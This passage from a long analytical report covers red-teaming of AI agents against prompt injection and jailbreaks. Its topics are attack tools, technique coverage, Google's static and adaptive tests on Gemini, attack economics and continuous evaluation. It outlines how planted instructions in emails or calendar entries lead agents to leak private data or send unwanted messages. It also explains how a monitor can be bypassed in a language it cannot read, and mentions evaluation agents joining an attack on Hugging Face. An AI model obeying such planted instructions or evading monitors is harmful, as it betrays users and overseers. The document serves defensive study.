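where 0.375 is the share of hijacked tasks in the two samples together. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6 per cent of the time, slightly more than the usual limit of 5.

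Both copies faced the same 40 tasks, however, so a better test would count only the tasks on which their results differed. The result of that test would depend on how many tasks both copies failed, which can't be worked out from the totals. If all 11 of the RL-Hammer copy's failures were among the other copy's 19, only the other copy failed on the eight tasks where they differed, and the p-value would be about 0.008. If they never failed on the same task, they differed on 30 tasks, with the other copy failing 19 and the RL-Hammer copy 11, and the p-value would be about 0.20.

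The other three cases add little evidence, because the gap in each is only one or two tasks and PISmith did better in one of them. If a coin toss had decided each case, PISmith would have done worse in at least three of the four about 31 per cent of the time.

The Llama results are also a poor test of quantity, because the two collections were nearly the same size (1,783 and 1,671 attacks). Only the Qwen results compare a much larger collection with a smaller one, and they conflict. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a larger collection generally makes a defence worse. He and colleagues claim only that more successful red teaming doesn't guarantee a stronger defence, and their results support that: PISmith broke about twice as many Qwen tasks but didn't consistently improve the defence.

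### One trick in many wordings

He and colleagues suspect that both tools got stuck repeating a trick that worked. A tool can keep earning rewards by using the same trick on one task after another, which researchers call mode collapse. A model trained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist that trick but remain vulnerable to others.

Both tools include features meant to prevent this, but they act on the text rather than the technique. RL-Hammer can earn a reward for attacks that share few words or differ in overall meaning. Its developers reported that it earned this reward by changing capitalization and adding irrelevant text. PISmith encourages less predictable word choices, but does so less once enough attacks succeed.

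To compare the attacks by technique rather than wording, the researchers had a small AI model describe how each successful attack diverted the agent, leaving out the details of the task. A program condensed these descriptions into a list of up to 32 recurring techniques. Another AI model then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained ChatInject, the static attack from the final test. If a tool kept finding new and useful techniques, this score should have risen as its collection of attacks grew.

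RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 with Qwen and 0.35 with Llama. PISmith's stopped improving or drifted down after the first two of nine stages. This supports the suspicion that both tools were repeating their attacks, which would explain why PISmith's extra successes added so little. Repetition doesn't explain why the agent trained on PISmith's attacks did worse than the one trained on RL-Hammer's, because both tools had stopped improving.

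The score also depends on an AI model whose judgements nobody has checked against human labels, and it covers only one family of unseen attacks. He and colleagues acknowledge that narrow coverage may not be the only reason for the difference.

### Rewarding new techniques

PIPETTE is the researchers' remedy. Its attacker earns the usual reward for success and an extra one for novelty:

extra reward = success × (1 − how well known techniques explain the attack)

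Success is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it doesn't. If known techniques fully explain a successful attack, it earns nothing extra, even if its wording is new. If they explain only a fifth of it, it earns 0.8. A failed attack earns nothing, so the tool isn't rewarded for strange text that has no effect. The program rebuilds its list of known techniques every 25 training steps and keeps the earlier entries, so the tool isn't rewarded for returning to an old technique either.

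The new attacker also succeeded more often. Against Qwen3-4B, it succeeded on 70.54 per cent of the practice tasks and collected 8,299 attacks. Training on its attacks gave the strongest defence for both models under both training methods. The most successful unseen attack hijacked Qwen in 8 tasks after training with rewards and 1 after training by imitation. For Llama, it was 4 tasks after rewards and 2 after imitation.

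The improvement is more consistent than the difference between the two older tools, but its cause is less certain. PIPETTE's collection was the largest as well as the most varied, and its attacker practised on 12 tasks at each step, compared with 4 for the others. Size alone is unlikely to explain the improvement for Qwen, where PIPETTE's collection was only 16 per cent larger than PISmith's, but a better-controlled test would use the same number of attacks from each tool.

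*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites jailbreak research by Dabas and colleagues in which models trained on more techniques resisted unseen attacks better, with the same amount of training material. It also cites an earlier prompt-injection study, led by L. He, in which the added training attacks clustered on two templates and the success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7 to 30.7 per cent. The concern about narrow training therefore doesn't depend only on the 40 AgentDojo tasks.

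### What happens to ordinary usefulness

An agent can resist every planted instruction by refusing to work, so He and colleagues counted how many of 97 ordinary tasks each model completed when nobody was attacking it. The table shows models trained on PIPETTE's attacks with the two standard methods and with a new one the researchers designed.

| Model | Before training | Rewards | Imitation | PIPETTE's training method |
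|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60 | 58 | 57 | 63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 34 | 29 | 40 |

The new method trains the agent to check whether what it has just read contains instructions, and whether each action it plans serves the user's request. It also scores each fragment of the agent's output. A fragment scores well if an agent told to ignore the planted text would be more likely to produce it than one told to obey it. This gives more precise feedback than a single mark for the whole task, which would be the same whether the agent obeyed the attacker or gave up.

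Gains of three tasks and one task are too small to show that the agents became more useful, but PIPETTE's training did not reduce the number of these tasks they completed. The training method explains this result, not the reward for new techniques, because both models completed fewer tasks when standard methods trained them on the same attacks. More varied attacks may have reduced the loss, since in three of the four cases that used standard methods, agents trained on PIPETTE's attacks completed more ordinary tasks than agents trained on either of the other collections.

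The complete system also worked on larger models. Before PIPETTE's training, the stronger adaptive attack hijacked Qwen3.6-27B in 70 per cent of the 40 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in 92.5 per cent. After training, those rates fell to 5 and 10 per cent respectively. However, Qwen3.6-27B completed the user's own task less often under attack, in 87.5 to 90 per cent of cases, down from 97.5 per cent.

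### Does this carry over to frontier models?

He and colleagues compared narrow and varied collections only on small models, with about four and eight billion parameters. The model that wrote the adaptive attacks in the final test was equally small. The results may not hold for the most capable models, which could draw broader lessons from the same examples. For instance, a small model might learn only to distrust announcements that a task is finished, while a more capable one might learn never to take orders from an email.

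In preliminary experiments for GPT-Red at a frontier company, Wallace and colleagues also found that attackers trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Training against many defenders with different strengths helped, because no single strategy worked against all of them. When the researchers trained an attacker against nine defenders, attacks that succeeded on one did not always succeed on the others.

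There is less evidence about defenders. Damianakis and Psounis cite an Anthropic report on early versions of Claude Opus 5.5. After Anthropic trained these versions to recognise instructions planted in tool results, they became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pasted. This suggests that narrow training can leave gaps in a frontier model too, although this gap concerned where the attack arrived rather than which technique it used.

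According to the same account, Google rewards the automated red teamer it uses on Gemini 4 for finding fundamentally different techniques, not for new wordings. This shows that Google thinks avoiding repetition is worth the effort, but it doesn't show how much variety improves the defence. To measure that, researchers would have to train two copies of a frontier model on equal numbers of attacks, one on a narrow set and the other on a varied set, and then test both against techniques that neither had seen.

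### Counting techniques as well as successes

A red team can detect repetition by reporting technique coverage:

technique coverage = techniques with at least one successful attack ÷ techniques on the list

In this invented example, two tools attack the same 100 tasks. Each broken task counts once, under the technique that broke it.

| Technique | Tasks broken by tool A | Tasks broken by tool B |
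|---|---|---|
| Announce that the user's task is finished | 52 | 12 |
| Pose as an administrator | 18 | 9 |
| Invent an emergency | 0 | 8 |
| Disguise the instruction as ordinary data | 0 | 6 |
| Write in another language | 0 | 5 |
| Present the request as part of a story | 0 | 0 |
| **Attack success rate** | **70%** | **40%** |
| **Technique coverage** | **2 of 6 (33%)** | **5 of 6 (83%)** |

A developer who trained a model on tool A's attacks would have no examples of three techniques that tool B showed to work. A report that gives only the success rate leaves this out and makes tool A look better.

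Damianakis and Psounis argue that evaluations should report both numbers, because a system is only as secure as its weakest point. Testing some techniques and leaving out others can make a product look safer than it is. They cite a Google test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60 per cent of scenarios, with 150 attempts allowed. The figure fell to 36 per cent when the attacker had to use one technique, which disguises planted text as a new turn in the conversation. The general attacker could also use that technique but evidently did not use it fully.

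They also cite a comparison of two search methods from a project called ASPIRE. A search that concentrated on what had already worked succeeded in 45.5 per cent of cases and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. One that kept exploring succeeded in 40.0 per cent of cases and found 81.

Coverage can also mislead, because a tool that succeeds only once with each technique, after thousands of failures, has full coverage but may pose little danger in practice. Coverage also tends to grow with the number of successes, so a fair comparison should use samples of equal size. Buyers can use the two numbers together. Zorz suggests that when a vendor says it has tested an agent against thousands of successful attacks, customers should wonder how many were the same attack.

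### Who decides what counts as a different technique

One objection to measuring coverage is that it depends on how the list's author divides up the techniques. Suppose the author splits "announce that the user's task is finished" into four techniques, by whether the announcement imitates a receipt, a status message, a log entry or a note from a colleague. If tool A has used all four and tool B only one, each tool now covers five of the nine techniques on the list. Tool B has lost its lead even though neither tool has done anything new.

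Damianakis and Psounis's own work is open to this objection. They wrote PIATLAS, a list of 34 techniques in six classes, built an attack tool that works through it, and then used the same list to measure the tool's coverage. That measure favors a tool built from the list.

The best reply is that a published list makes these choices visible and applies them equally to every tool. Success rates also depend on the choice of goals, number of tries and judge, and people still report them. Critics of a list can relabel the same attacks using a different one and see whether the ranking changes.

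Damianakis and Psounis took some precautions of this kind. The AI models that labelled the attacks were given only the text, not which tool had written it or which technique the attack was meant to use. The researchers also compared the tools at equal numbers of successes and, without using the list of techniques, measured how much the attacks' texts differed. On that measure, across all scenarios, a rival tool did as well as theirs or better, depending on the software used to compare the texts. They have not yet tried a different list of techniques, which would answer the objection most directly.

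PIPETTE derives its list of techniques from the attacks themselves instead of using a ready-made one. That suits a tool designed to improve on its own past results, but it makes comparisons between tools harder, because each would end up with a different list.

Coverage of 83 per cent refers only to the entries on one list, which can't include a technique nobody has thought of. The individual rows are more useful than the total, because an empty row shows a tester what to try next. But the rows don't show how much damage each technique can do. Five techniques that each produce a rude reply matter less than one that empties a bank account, so testers still need to start from the possible harm when choosing which rows to spend time on.

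## Continuous evaluation: why a passed test expires

Even a red team that has tried every technique on its list knows only how one version of a product behaved during the test. Ahmad and colleagues warn that models and systems often change after release. Findings from a one-time test may understate the risks of the updated product, or describe risks it no longer has.

Companies promise "continuous" evaluation, but they use the word for three activities: rerunning the same tests, testing with attacks that adapt to the defence, and watching what happens after release. A company can do any one of these without the others.

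### What each activity can find

Regression tests rerun a fixed set of attacks to check whether a new version of a model resists them less well than the old one. If the same 1,000 attacks succeeded 20 times against the old version and 90 times against the new one, a change in the attacks can't explain the difference. But a fixed set becomes less informative as developers train against it, because the model may learn to resist those attacks and little else.

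An adaptive attacker keeps changing its methods until it gets past the defence, as a determined criminal would. This makes the results more realistic but harder to compare, because each version of the product faces different attacks.

Watching real use covers the finished product and the people who use it. According to Ahmad and colleagues, only testing after release fully represents a product's safety, because it includes how the company enforces its rules and responds to attacks. But the information arrives after users have had access, when a failure may already have hurt someone.

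Continuous evaluation also depends on outsiders reporting what they find. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them.

### Why a result goes out of date

The most obvious reason is that the product changes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a full set of safety tests and feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before the model's April release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also tested the safeguards. In six hours it developed a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, so AISI's result applied to an earlier version, and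 AISI could not verify how well the final one worked.

An update can also weaken a protection that nobody has touched. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the example of a weaker model that monitors a more capable model's conversations. If the capable model understands a language or code that the monitor doesn't, an attacker can use that language or code to get past the monitor. Upgrading the capable model without the monitor could therefore make the monitor less effective.

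Attackers learn too, and a release lets many more people study the defences. OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser with a built-in ChatGPT agent, in October 2025, and says it had spent a long time working on the browser's defences before then. Fortune (2025) reported that several social media users had already shown successful prompt injections against Atlas, one of which used hidden commands to copy text to the user's clipboard.

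It is harder to find a clear example of a result that expired only because people began using a product differently. The closest is the move from chatbots to agents, although there the product changed along with its use. A planted instruction in an email can spoil a summary, but it can do much more damage if the user has also given the model permission to send messages, a risk that tests of the summariser don't cover.

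Finally, a fix can create a new weakness. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn of this but give no example. It happened with early versions of Claude Opus 5.5, where training against instructions planted in tool results made the model more vulnerable to instructions planted in pasted text. A team that reran only the tool-result tests would have recorded an improvement and missed the new weakness.

### How Google tested Gemini's defences

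Google DeepMind published the most detailed comparison of static and adaptive attacks on a company's own model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of whether instructions planted in an email or calendar entry could make Gemini send a user's private data to an attacker.

Each trial began with an invented conversation containing a passport number, a US social security number or a password-reset token. The user then asked Gemini to summarize the latest email or a meeting invitation, and the text Gemini retrieved contained the attacker's instruction. The attack succeeded only if Gemini called the function that would send the correct data to the attacker. A program could check this, so the scores did not depend on an AI judge.

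The attacker knew neither the private data nor the earlier conversation. For each scenario, the researchers created 2,000 conversations, refined the attack on some of them, and measured its success on 500 others. A high score therefore meant that a single instruction could work against many strangers.

Three programs wrote the attacks:

- **TAP** (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) uses one AI model to write instructions and another to discard weak ones and suggest improvements. It sees only Gemini's responses.
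- **Actor-Critic** also has one model writing and another advising, but it can see how probable the harmful response was, even when Gemini did not give it.
- **Beam Search** adds random fragments of text to an instruction and keeps those that make the harmful response more probable.

In every scenario, at least one of the three attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.0 Flash with no defences in more than 70 per cent of test conversations. Creating a highly successful instruction cost less than $10.

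The researchers then added eight defences, one at a time. For the static test, they developed attacks against the undefended model and replayed them against each defence. For the adaptive test, they developed the attacks with the defence in place. The table gives the static and then the adaptive success rates for attempts to steal a passport number through the calendar.

| Defence | Actor-Critic | Beam Search | TAP |
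|---|---|---|---|
| Description and examples of attacks, placed before the retrieved text | 46.2% → 59.8% | 34.4% → 66.6% | 67.6% → 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | 18.0% → 82.4% | 13.0% → 64.8% | 75.2% → 82.2% |
| Paraphrasing the retrieved text | 53.0% → 31.2% | 17.6% → 4.8% | 77.4% → 95.2% |
| Warning not to reveal private data, placed after the retrieved text | 5.8% → 8.4% | 0.2% → 0.0% | 1.2% → 10.8% |
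| Filter for improbable strings of text | 65.4% → 75.0% | 97.8% → 68.0% | 99.8% → 62.4% |
| Gemini checks for an attack itself | 44.2% → 54.6% | 21.2% → 66.2% | 18.0% → 26.0% |
| Separate model compares the response with the retrieved text | 68.2% → 5.0% | 0.4% → 14.8% | 37.6% → 10.8% |
| Separate model compares the response with the user's request | 0.2% → 0.0% | 0.4% → 0.4% | 0.4% → 3.0% |

The adaptive attack did at least as well as the static one in 16 of the 24 comparisons. The results for Spotlighting, one of the mitigations in Microsoft's 2026 report, show the danger of relying on old attacks. Against it, the replayed Actor-Critic attack succeeded 18 per cent of the time and the adaptive version 82.4 per cent.

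In the other eight comparisons, the adaptive attack did worse. Most strikingly, Actor-Critic's success rate fell from 68.2 to 5.0 per cent against the defence that used a separate model to compare Gemini's response with the retrieved text. Anyone who ran only the adaptive Actor-Critic test would have thought this defence nearly perfect. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences give the attacking program confusing feedback, so its search fails even though the model is still vulnerable to an attack developed elsewhere. They recommend running both kinds of test, and a cautious developer would judge each defence by its worst result. Very small differences mean little, since a change from 0.2 to 0.0 per cent is one conversation in 500.

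A weak attack can also improve with very little effort. In a side experiment, a plain instruction succeeded in 4 per cent of 500 conversations. Its success rate rose to 32 per cent after 100 rounds of randomly removing vowels and changing capital letters, with the best version kept each time.

### What training changed in Gemini 2.5

Google trained the next model, Gemini 2.5, on successful attacks paired with the correct responses. Before running new attacks, the team replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. Their success rate fell from 92 per cent on the old model to 18 per cent on the new one.

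The adaptive results were much less reassuring. TAP's success rate at using planted text to misuse the email function fell from 99.8 to 53.6 per cent. For the calendar function, which Google had left out of the training to see whether the protection would carry over, it fell only from 100 to 94.6 per cent. Beam Search's success rate fell sharply, to 4.2 per cent for email and zero for the calendar. Across the three attacks and two functions, the average fall was 47 percentage points, but an attacker can choose the method that still works. Shi and colleagues write that without the adaptive tests they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

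Adding the warning about private data to Gemini 2.5 reduced TAP's success rate on the calendar task from 94.6 to 6.2 per cent. With the same warning, the rate on Gemini 2.0 was 10.8 per cent. Most of the protection therefore came from the warning, which may not suit a real product because users sometimes want an assistant to share private information with people they trust.

The researchers draw five lessons:

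1. A more capable model isn't necessarily more secure. They had tested successive versions of Gemini since early 2024, and its resistance to planted instructions had not improved nearly as much as its general abilities. Models that follow instructions better were sometimes easier to attack.
2. Tests of a defence must include attacks that adapt to it.
3. Training a model on attacks can make it more resistant without making it noticeably less useful.
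4. No single defence is enough, so developers need protection in both the model and the system around it.
5. Tests should concentrate on harms that attackers want to cause, especially attacks that work on many people.

The experiments support the second lesson best. Part of the evidence for the third is that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about as well as other leading models on a public site where people vote on answers. That score shows the model was good, but not whether it would have been better without the training.

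The tests also covered only the core model, without the other protections in Google's products, and only attacks that needed a single harmful action. Google used the same attack programs for training and testing, so the results don't measure how well Gemini 2.5 would resist different ones.

### The loop in Google Workspace

Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes how Google turned this kind of testing into a routine for the products that include Gmail and Docs:

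1. Google collects attacks from its human testers, its automated testers, outside researchers whom it pays for reports, and public sources such as blogs and social media. It also invites researchers to live events where they can attack features before release.
2. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether they already have it, label it by technique and impact, and assign it to someone. It then goes into a central catalogue.
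3. A tool called Simula generates variants of the attack. Google uses some to train its defences and keeps others for testing them.
4. Teams update the defences. They can change a simple rule quickly, for example by blocking a particular pattern of text. Retraining a classifier or Gemini itself takes longer.
5. Google simulates attacks on several Workspace products with the changed defence switched on and then off.

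The comparison in the last step is useful because many parts of a product change at once. If attacks succeeded less often in May than in April, the cause might be the new classifier or a change to the email function. Running the same test with and without the classifier shows whether the classifier made a difference.

The loop combines all three kinds of continuous evaluation, but the generated variants all start from attacks that Google already knows. A defence could block every unseen variant and still fail against a new technique, which is the problem PIPETTE's developers tried to address. Gavish reports that training reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini but doesn't give the rates. The only figure he gives is a 75 per cent boost in generating synthetic data, which measures the loop's output and not its effect on security.

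### Browser agents at OpenAI and Anthropic

An agent that browses the web can encounter planted instructions on any page and act on them using the user's accounts. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a loop in which an automated attacker, developed before GPT-Red, searches for such attacks. Like GPT-Red, this attacker tests and revises its planted instructions before choosing a final version. It can also read the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show outsiders. This access should help it find weaknesses before outsiders do.

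In one demonstration, the attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI says the attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports. In response to a new class of attacks, the company released a retrained agent and stronger safeguards in December 2025, about two months after Atlas's launch. It also plans to imitate attacks it sees in real use and feed them into the same loop. The post gives no success rates from before or after the update, so it shows that OpenAI responded quickly but not how much safer Atlas became.

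Anthropic has published more numbers for Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude act in a user's browser. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* reports that safeguards cut the success rate of attacks from 23.6 to 11.2 per cent during the early trial. On a set of attacks aimed at browsers, the rate fell from 35.7 per cent to zero. The extension thus blocked every attack in one set but still failed against about one in nine in a wider set.

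Anthropic later used an adaptive attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Claude Sonnet 4, 10.7 per cent of attacks succeeded with the extension's original safeguards and 2.0 per cent with newer ones. Against the newer Claude Opus 4.5, 1.4 per cent succeeded with the newer safeguards and 8.0 per cent without any. Anthropic says that even a 1 per cent success rate is a meaningful risk.

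The risk depends on how many attempts an attacker gets, because these percentages are per attack. If each attempt had an independent 1.4 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰, or about 76 per cent. Real attempts resemble one another and tend to fail together, so the true chance is probably lower, but it could still be far above 1.4 per cent.

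The newest results are better still. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5's browser agent in 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. The "may" in the headline is justified, because by the method used earlier for clean runs, the true success rate in the browser test could be as high as about 2.3 per cent, even if the 129 scenarios fairly represent what users will meet. A new attack technique could also change the result without any change to Opus 5.

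### Making attacks cost more than they yield

Microsoft's eighth lesson is that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. Bullwinkel and colleagues say this is because people make mistakes that an attacker with enough resources can exploit, and because society's rules about what an AI system may do will change. They also cite theoretical and experimental work which found that if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it.

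That last result shows only that such a prompt exists. An attacker still has to find it, which may take a lot of effort. The result also covers only what the model writes, while the surrounding system determines what happens next. For example, an attacker can't trick an assistant into sending money if the system gives it no way to do so.

Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore borrow computer security's economic aim of making a successful attack cost more than the attacker gains. They expect prompt injection to follow the path of buffer overflows, a common flaw of the early 2000s in which a program writes more data than its memory space can hold. Better engineering made those flaws much less of a problem but did not eliminate them. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) and OpenAI's post on Atlas state much the same aim.

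For an attacker who keeps trying until something works,

expected cost per success = cost per try ÷ success rate

At $0.10 a try, an attack with a 1 per cent success rate takes an average of 100 tries and costs $10 per success. At a 0.01 per cent rate, it takes 10,000 tries and costs $1,000. If each success earns the criminal $50, the attack is worth making only at the higher success rate. It is still possible at the lower rate, and a criminal who stood to earn $5,000 would still attempt it.

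The calculation changes if a successful attack works more than once.

| Success rate per try | Expected cost of finding an attack | Cost per victim if it then works on 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 | $0.01 |
| 0.1% | $100 | $0.10 |
| 0.01% | $1,000 | $1.00 |

This is why Shi and colleagues concentrated on instructions that work in many conversations. An attacker who spends $10 to create one can spread the cost over everyone who receives it. Defenders can reduce this advantage by finding and blocking a successful attack quickly, which is the economic reason to monitor real use. Banning accounts also helps, because losing a $5 account every 50 tries raises an attacker's cost per try from $0.10 to $0.20 and doubles every figure in the second column.

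The economic aim suits fraud better than terrorism. Someone who wants to build a chemical weapon isn't comparing the cost of a jailbreak with expected revenue, and may pay far more than a thief would. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that laws can also raise the cost of an attack by punishing attackers and requiring companies to meet security standards.

Strengthening one product's defenses may also send attackers to another. A person looking for forbidden information can try several companies' models and use whichever one provides it. A thief who wants a particular user's emails has less choice, because the attack must work on the assistant connected to that user's inbox.

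### Is the cost of an attack rising?

AISI measures the effort an attack takes by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In its trends report, it compares two tests of safeguards against biological misuse, carried out six months apart. The first took 10 minutes because the testers could use a publicly known weakness. The second required a new attack and took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. Even so, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

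The increase shows what stronger safeguards can achieve, but it isn't an industry-wide trend. AISI compared two different systems, and it found much less progress on other kinds of misuse and on models that anyone can download. The strength of safeguards depended mainly on how much effort a company put into them. General ability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness across models in a public attack competition.

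The newest figures don't show a further rise. The universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 took about six hours in 2026, though it concerned cybersecurity, which may be harder to defend because legitimate users ask similar questions. Penligent, a security vendor, reports that OpenAI's system card for the later GPT-5.6 describes AISI finding universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the particular attacks it learned about, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

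Counting expert hours also leaves out automated work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI's red team sending thousands of automated prompts to an unnamed system until it gave a forbidden answer. As automated tools improve, an attack may take fewer expert hours even if the safeguards stay the same.

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation that Gleave heads, measures cost in dollars. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a test in which a program combined known jailbreak techniques and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area.

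| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |

The range matters more than the exact amounts. Some of the techniques that worked were on public forums, where FAR.AI says a person could find them in about 15 minutes. Every weakness FAR.AI found already had a known defence.

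FAR.AI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol and AISI's success against GPT-5.6 seem to conflict because the two tests measured different things. FAR.AI assumed a low-effort attacker using its program, while AISI's specialists could study the safeguards and invent new methods. OpenAI had also fixed the attacks that AISI reported before release. So $14,000 may not be the price for every attacker. At an assumed $200 an hour, a specialist who needed ten hours would cost $2,000.

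### When is a product ready for release?

If testing can never be complete, it seems to offer no reason to release a product today instead of next month, or ever. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft advise repeating the break-fix cycle until a system withstands a wide range of attacks, but they don't specify how wide. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, writing that red teaming needs thresholds set by people outside the company.

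The economic aim can supply part of a rule for how much to test. Suppose a company wants to be 95 per cent confident that an attack costs at least $1,000 per success, and each try costs $0.10. It must show that the success rate is no higher than 0.01 per cent, which takes about 30,000 tries without a success (three divided by 0.0001) and costs $3,000. The same ratio holds for any amount, so the company should be willing to spend about three times what a successful attack is worth to the attacker, and release the product only if every try fails.

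The rule has serious limits. The company has to guess what an attack is worth, its test attacks must be about as good as a real attacker's, and it has to repeat the process for each kind of harm. For a harm as serious as help with a biological weapon, no dollar figure makes sense, and a company may need to set a limit on the danger itself. The rule still separates two decisions that the objection treats as one. A company can decide in advance what result justifies a release, then keep testing because that result will expire.

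FAR.AI's Minimal Standard is a simpler minimum, a list of attacks that a leading model should withstand, all of which other developers already defend against. Its technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that a model that passes isn't necessarily secure, but one that fails is behind the state of the art in security. A regulator or customer could reject a model for failing, but a pass would not be enough to approve one. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks and defences change, so a pass would need a date and a version number.

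### Testing at the pace of releases

Frequent releases leave less time for testing. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. It was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, the independent tester Artificial Analysis reported that month in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. The schedule alone doesn't show that Google tested Neon too little, because several models can be in development at once and testing may begin months before a release.

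A company that releases a model every two weeks has time to run some kinds of tests on each one. Rerunning a fixed set of attacks may take hours, and Anthropic's automated attacker took only a day or two. But Anthropic's bug bounty and two of the expert exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed took months. The company can't repeat such long tests for every model, so it has to rely partly on results from earlier ones.

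Those results may not carry over to newer models. FAR.AI's $278 figure is for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by November customers could not use it to work out what an attack on Gemini 4 Neon would cost. FAR.AI says it will add new models as companies release them, but each result will arrive after people have started using the model. Outside testers who get access before release face a different difficulty. AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, but checking the final repair required another round of testing.

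## Integration with development: how findings change the product

Even frequent testing makes a product safer only if someone acts on the findings. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after AISI broke them. It could instead have released the model unchanged and still truthfully told customers that outside experts had tested it.

A red-team finding is best considered integrated into development once it has led to a decision about whether the behaviour is acceptable, a fix if it isn't, and a lasting test to check whether the failure has returned.

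Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, describe red teaming as an occasional, isolated exercise whose findings rarely enter a permanent set of tests. They interviewed five people who build applications on language models, such as banking chatbots, and found that teams often kept their test cases as a list in a shared document. In one team, three developers sent the application about 100 queries in a session of an hour or two and settled on its standing instructions if the answers looked good. Another team could arrange a proper human review only about once a month. Five interviews can't show how common these practices are, but I find the researchers' explanation believable. They say formal evaluation takes too much time and labour to repeat after every change to a prompt.

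### Four stages of access

What a developer can do with a finding depends partly on when the tester gets access. Ahmad and colleagues describe four stages at which OpenAI may bring in outside testers.

| What testers receive | What testing can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model without safeguards | Its early abilities, and the dangers that later training must deal with | How safe the product will be, or everything the finished model will be able to do |
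| An unreleased model with some safeguards | Whether the model's refusals hold, and what further training has added to its abilities | How safe the product will be |
| An unreleased model with safeguards in both the model and the system | Whether protections such as filters work | Possibly, how well the company detects abuse and enforces its rules |
| The released product | How all the protections work together, including account enforcement and connected tools | Anything before users have had access |

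Red teaming in the first stage, before a model has finished training, is a limited guide to the final product. An unfinished model is harder to use and less helpful, so a tester may fail to get dangerous advice simply because the model is clumsy. Findings can also be out of date by the time the developer reads them, because already planned training may remove the problem.

Skipping the early stages of testing can also hide weaknesses in the model. Suppose a model gives accurate instructions for making a poison, and a filter in the finished product blocks them. A tester who sees only the finished product will report that it is safe. The developer will not learn that the filter is the only protection, and someone might later loosen it to reduce false alarms.

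Tests themselves need to be contained. In July 2026, about 700 agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the non-profit AI evaluator METR.

### How DALL-E 3's testers shaped an automatic check

Open-ended testing exposed gaps in DALL-E 3, but before fixing them, OpenAI had to decide which of the testers' examples were failures. Ahmad and colleagues call this a key challenge. An example may break an existing policy, comply with it, or fall outside all of the company's policies. In the last case, staff must decide whether to write a new policy or change how they want the model to behave. A realistic picture of a flooded city, for instance, could illustrate a novel or accompany a false news report, so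 staff can't tell from the picture alone which rule should apply.

OpenAI then chose some of the problem areas and used GPT-4 to expand the testers' prompts into a much larger set of similar ones. In DALL-E 3, a language model receives the user's request and writes the prompt for the image generator. A classifier based on GPT-4 checked whether this language model refused each forbidden request or rewrote it to comply with the policy.

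OpenAI can rerun such a check on every new version at little cost, without inviting the testers back. But the check examines text, so it could miss an innocent-looking prompt that produces a forbidden picture. GPT-4 also wrote the additional prompts and judged the results, so both steps could miss a kind of request that GPT-4 didn't recognise as harmful.

The choice of policy can make the later test easier or harder to write. When testers found that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice, OpenAI decided that the assistant should always use its preset voices, rather than trying to define which imitations were dangerous. It built evaluations that detect any other voice. A program can check that rule without judging whether someone meant to commit fraud.

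### Anthropic's path from experts to repeatable tests

Anthropic's *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* (2024) describes how outside specialists, including a researcher from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested Claude before that year's elections. They began with questions an ordinary voter might ask, such as which forms of identification Ohio accepts, then tested deliberate misuse. They tried each prompt several times and wrote down the correct or preferred answer.

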